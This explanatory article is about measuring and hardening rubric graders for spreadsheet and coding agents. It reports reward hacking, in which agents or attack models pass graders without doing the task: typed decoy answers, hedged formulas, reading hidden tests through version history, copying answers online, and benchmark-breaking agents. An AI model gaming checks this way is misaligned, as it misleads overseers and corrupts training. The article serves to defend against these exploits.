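An overall score can hide whether a grader's errors are false passes or false rejections. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compares two rubric graders whose overall scores were too close to separate, although one made about 45 more false rejections each time it graded the test set. The paper also argues that a false pass can teach an agent to repeat bad work, while a false rejection can slow learning but "does not reward failures". It did not measure either effect.

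GRPO blurs this distinction because it compares attempts with each other. Suppose a unique-match grader receives eight attempts, seven like workbook B and one like workbook F. The seven honest workbooks fail because they repeat the label, and the one with the typed answer passes, so training makes typing the answer more likely. If the grader had accepted B, all eight attempts would have passed and F would have gained no advantage.

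### Eight graders on the same six workbooks

The table shows each lookup rule with and without the changed-input test. Workbooks A, B and C did the task, and D, E and F did not.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | False rejections | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-match | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | None | D, F |
| First-match with test | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | None | None |
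| Unique-match | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | B, C | F |
| Unique-match with test | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | B, C | None |
| Any-match | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | None | D, E, F |
| Any-match with test | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | None | E |
| All-match | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | C | F |
| All-match with test | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | C | None |

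First-match with the test has a perfect record here, but only because of the order of the cells in C and E.

All-match with the test doesn't depend on order, and it wrongly rejects only C. A qualified label fixes this. If the task asks for "Exit equity value (base case)", the grader finds only 412.6 in C and grades all six workbooks correctly. The prompt has to state the label, because otherwise A and B probably wouldn't contain it and the grader would find nothing in them.

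Six constructed examples can illustrate how the rules work, but they can't be used to estimate how often each rule goes wrong, which depends on how common each kind of workbook is. If 75% of honest workbooks looked like A, 20% like B and 5% like C, unique-match would reject 25% of them and all-match 5%. On a task that asked for three scenarios, most honest workbooks might look like C, and all-match without a qualified label would reject those.

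The examples may also understate how often the changed-input test rejects honest workbooks. It adds no false rejections here, but none of the honest workbooks contains a Goal Seek result or a macro.

### What existing spreadsheet graders reject

Literature searches in late 2026 found no false-rejection rate for a label lookup. The nearest figures come from graders that are given the cells to read.

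Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, had three models attempt 259 tasks from *SpreadsheetBench 2* and graded the 777 resulting workbooks with the benchmark's cell comparison. A workbook passed only if every target cell was right and at least 99.8% of the other cells were unchanged. Of the 331 workbooks with at least 95% of their target cells right, 42.6% failed. That figure overstates false rejections, because a single wrong cell can be a serious error in a financial model.

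The comparison failed 37 of the 227 workbooks with every target cell right, or 16%, and passed the other 190. The 37 differed only in cells that the task had not asked the agent to change. This rate is a better guide to how many honest workbooks the comparison rejects than the count of all failures, though some of the 37 may have deserved to fail for damaging other parts of the file.

In one of them, the comparison penalised the agent for following instructions. The task was to audit a buyout model and fix problems including "hardcoded values that should be formulas". The agent replaced a typed rate of 5.3% with a link to the debt schedule, which calculates the same rate as 1.8% + 3.5%. The reference workbook still had the typed number, and the grader compared formulas, so it counted the link as an error. There were 45 other mismatches outside the target cells, some of which may have been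 real damage.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also tried a model judge with a rubric, which more often made the opposite error of passing poor workbooks. It failed only 2.4% of the nearly complete workbooks, but it passed 29.5% of the 312 workbooks with fewer than 80% of their target cells right. When only full marks counted as a pass, it passed 9.0% of the poor workbooks, but also only 63.4% of the nearly complete ones.

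A wrong reference workbook causes false rejections under any lookup rule. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours preparing *SpreadsheetBench 2*, but when Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI agents audit 19 of its tasks, the agents judged the reference wrong in 11. Several models' workbooks had already exposed a possible fault in the rubric for each of the 19, so the share of wrong references across the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

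The original SpreadsheetBench needed similar repairs. Shortcut (2025), which makes a spreadsheet agent, reviewed the 912 tasks with the benchmark's authors. They removed 216 and changed the reference file in 93 of the remaining 696 (13%). GPT for Work, a rival vendor, reports 30 failures on 400 tasks in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*, and considers 19 of them defensible answers that didn't match the reference. If it is right about all 19, the grader rejected about 5% of the acceptable answers, but the company was judging its own product.

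Coding benchmarks have the same difficulty. *Multi-step SWE* cites a 2024 review by OpenAI that flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, for tests that might reject valid solutions. To avoid this, *Multi-step SWE* mostly tests a program through the commands and file formats named in the instructions, not through its internal structure. Similarly, an agreed answer cell lets a spreadsheet agent lay out the rest of the workbook as it chooses.

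### How small errors add up

Poeltl and colleagues measured how often the model judge that applies 109 of their quality criteria wrongly flags good workbooks and how often it misses faults. For each criterion, they adapted a reference solution to make one workbook that clearly met it and another with a deliberate fault. The judge graded every workbook three times. It wrongly flagged the good workbook in 1 of 327 gradings (0.3%) and missed the fault in 11 of 327 (3.4%).

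On 12 workbooks built by agents and graded by experts, the same judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that the workbooks met and missed 11.1% of the violations. It had looked several times more accurate on the constructed examples than it was on real work. A label lookup tested only on workbooks as tidy as A to F would probably also look more accurate than it is.

With a 1.8% error rate per check, a perfect workbook would get through all 109 checks without a false alarm only about 14% of the time if the errors were independent (0.982^109). Poeltl and colleagues therefore let a workbook pass with up to eight violations, depending on their importance, as long as its final answers are correct. They calculate that a perfect workbook then passes 94.6% of the time. This leniency also lets through some workbooks with real faults.

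A grader that combines several defences has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a label rule, a formula check and a changed-input test each wrongly rejected 2% of honest workbooks, and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly reject 5.9%.

### Building a test set

Measuring false rejections requires honest workbooks from several analysts and agents, because someone who always writes each label once will never produce a workbook that unique-match wrongly rejects. The people who build the workbooks should not know the lookup rule, and someone else should confirm that each workbook meets the task's requirements.

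The author can then make bad versions of each honest workbook. Each version should contain a single known exploit, so that a wrong verdict points to its cause. For the exit equity task, the set might contain:

| Workbook | How to make it | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Give the task to several analysts and agents | Pass |
| Decoy | Change the debt to 185.0 and type 412.6 beside the label on a new first sheet | Fail |
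| Disguised decoy | Do the same, but rename the model's own label "Shareholder proceeds" | Fail |
| Typed values | Replace every formula with its current value | Fail |
| Hedge | Add two more formulas that treat the debt differently, all under the same label and in every possible order | Fail |
| Labels only | Keep the text and delete every number and formula | Fail |
| Empty | Save a blank workbook | Fail |

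The last two are worth including, even though they look easy, because published graders have got such cases wrong. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, correctly gave full marks to every reference solution, but some of its spreadsheet judges also gave credit to empty or corrupt files. The spreadsheet judges agreed with human scores on ordinary work more closely than its other judges did, so these simple tests are still needed when a grader agrees well with people.

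When the task supplies a starting file, an unchanged copy is worth adding. It would score about 50% on Poeltl and colleagues' scale, because many criteria concern structure and formatting that the file already has. It would not pass, because their pass rule also requires correct final answers.

The labels-only workbook can reveal a grader that reads blank cells as zero. If the correct answer is zero, as it often is for a count of loan breaches, such a grader would pass the workbook even though it contains no numbers.

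The author should set aside some workbooks of each kind until the rule is final. Otherwise it is easy to adjust a similarity threshold until it works only on the examples used to tune it.

### How many tests are enough

A clean result on a few tests says little. If the true false-pass rate is p, the chance of seeing no false passes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

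p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

| Independent tests with no errors | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If 300 independent decoys all fail, the author can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of decoys like them would pass. The result doesn't cover hedges, or decoys of a kind the author didn't think of. The same calculation applies to false rejections. A rule that accepts all 30 honest workbooks in a test set could still reject more than 9% of honest work.

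The tests also have to be independent. Making 30 decoys from each of ten honest workbooks gives 300 files, but if one workbook's layout confuses the grader, all 30 of its decoys may pass. The evidence is closer to ten tests than to 300. Poeltl and colleagues' 327 clean verdicts likewise come from 109 workbooks that the judge graded three times each.

A 1% limit may not be low enough for training. If the author checks 300 workbooks from the untrained agent and finds no false passes, false passes could still make up nearly 1% of its attempts. In Prime Intellect's experiments, training amplified a rewarded word that had appeared in only 0.16% of stories. Ruling out a false-pass rate that low would take about 1,900 workbooks with no false passes.

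### Attacking the grader before training

Sampling ordinary workbooks is an inefficient way to find rare exploits. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes a more direct method called fuzzing. A program generates many variations on wrong answers and runs each one through a faulty grader and a stricter one. The variations that only the faulty grader accepts show what to fix.

One faulty grader for arithmetic problems accepted any answer whose first number was correct. It passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marker such as "Final answer:" reduced this to 28. Also rejecting contradictory final answers didn't change the count, but reading the number more strictly brought it to zero.

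Another grader checked tool calls, which are instructions from a model to a program, written in JSON as named fields, or keys, and their values. If a key appears twice, the software reading it may keep one value and ignore the other, as a first-match lookup does with a repeated label. After several other fixes, the grader still accepted 124 of 500 wrong calls. Rejecting duplicate keys reduced that to 62, and requiring the response to be a single JSON object with nothing else around it reduced it to zero.

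These counts show which checks caught the most faults, but the researcher created both the faults and the test cases. All 500 tool calls were wrong, so the final zero doesn't measure how many good calls the strict grader would reject. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* describes an existing checking library that accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't read any of them.

A comparison of two mathematics graders did include correct answers. The more lenient one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and the stricter one accepted none. Neither rejected any of the 40 correct answers. But the stricter grader could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for the other. It might therefore reject correct answers in formats that the test didn't include, as an exact label match rejects "Equity value at exit".

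### Repairing a grader without losing honest work

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated both the attack and the repair. One model reads the grader's code and tries to pass without doing the task. When it succeeds, another model changes the grader to block the exploit, and the attacks resume. Before the system accepts a change, it applies three checks:

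1. A reviewer confirms that the change hasn't altered what the task requires.
2. The new grader must still pass a collection of known good solutions.
3. A model that has seen neither the grader nor those solutions must solve the task and pass.

They tested the results on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which agents use the command line. The figures below are for Claude Opus 5, which was stronger than the model that made the repairs.

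| Grader | Ordinary attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% |
| Repaired with the three checks | 91.2% | 12.1% |
| Repaired without the checks | 71.2% | 7.5% |

Without the checks, the repaired graders blocked more attacks, by less than 5 percentage points, but their pass rate on ordinary attempts was 20 points lower. The evidence comes from command-line tasks, and some of the lost passes could have been undeserved, but a gap this large is a good reason to retest honest work after every repair. Even with the checks, the losses were sometimes larger. On another set of 155 tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on ordinary attempts fell from 92.5% to 84.5%.

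Rerunning old solutions doesn't catch every false rejection. In one task, a proposed repair passed all 11 known solutions, but a fresh attempt showed that it would have discarded a file that an equally valid solution needed. A spreadsheet grader's author could make the same mistake by testing a stricter label rule only on workbooks like A. Every workbook would pass, and the author wouldn't learn that the rule rejects linked summaries until a new agent wrote one.

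Attackers can do very well against a grader that nobody has tested this way. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent to exploit eight prominent benchmarks. The agent scored at or near 100% on most of them without solving a single task. The audit shows what those graders would accept, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary agents cheat or how often the graders reject honest work.

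Luo and colleagues' audit of agents' passing attempts suggests that a grader's measured false-pass rate can quickly go out of date, because the rate could be much higher with the next agent. On SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, they compared tasks that several Claude models had all passed. They confirmed violations on 24% of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73% for the later Claude Fable 5. In later comparisons, the figure was 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The models did not all have the same access to the internet and to old versions of the code, which may explain some of these differences.

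They also found that blocking a known exploit may leave another way to the same answer. In one coding task, a repair blocked the recorded exploit, which read a hidden test through the project's version history. But a second copy of the test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts found it. A spreadsheet grader that ignores hidden sheets could fail in the same way if an agent moved its decoy to a hidden row.

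After each repair, Luo and colleagues run new attempts and check whether each pass is a new exploit or an honest solution. In a robot-modelling task, they blocked internet access after three models had copied the answer from a website. Each model then had three more attempts, and only one of the nine passed, by legitimate means. If none had passed, they would have reported the exploit as blocked but not considered the task ready for reuse.
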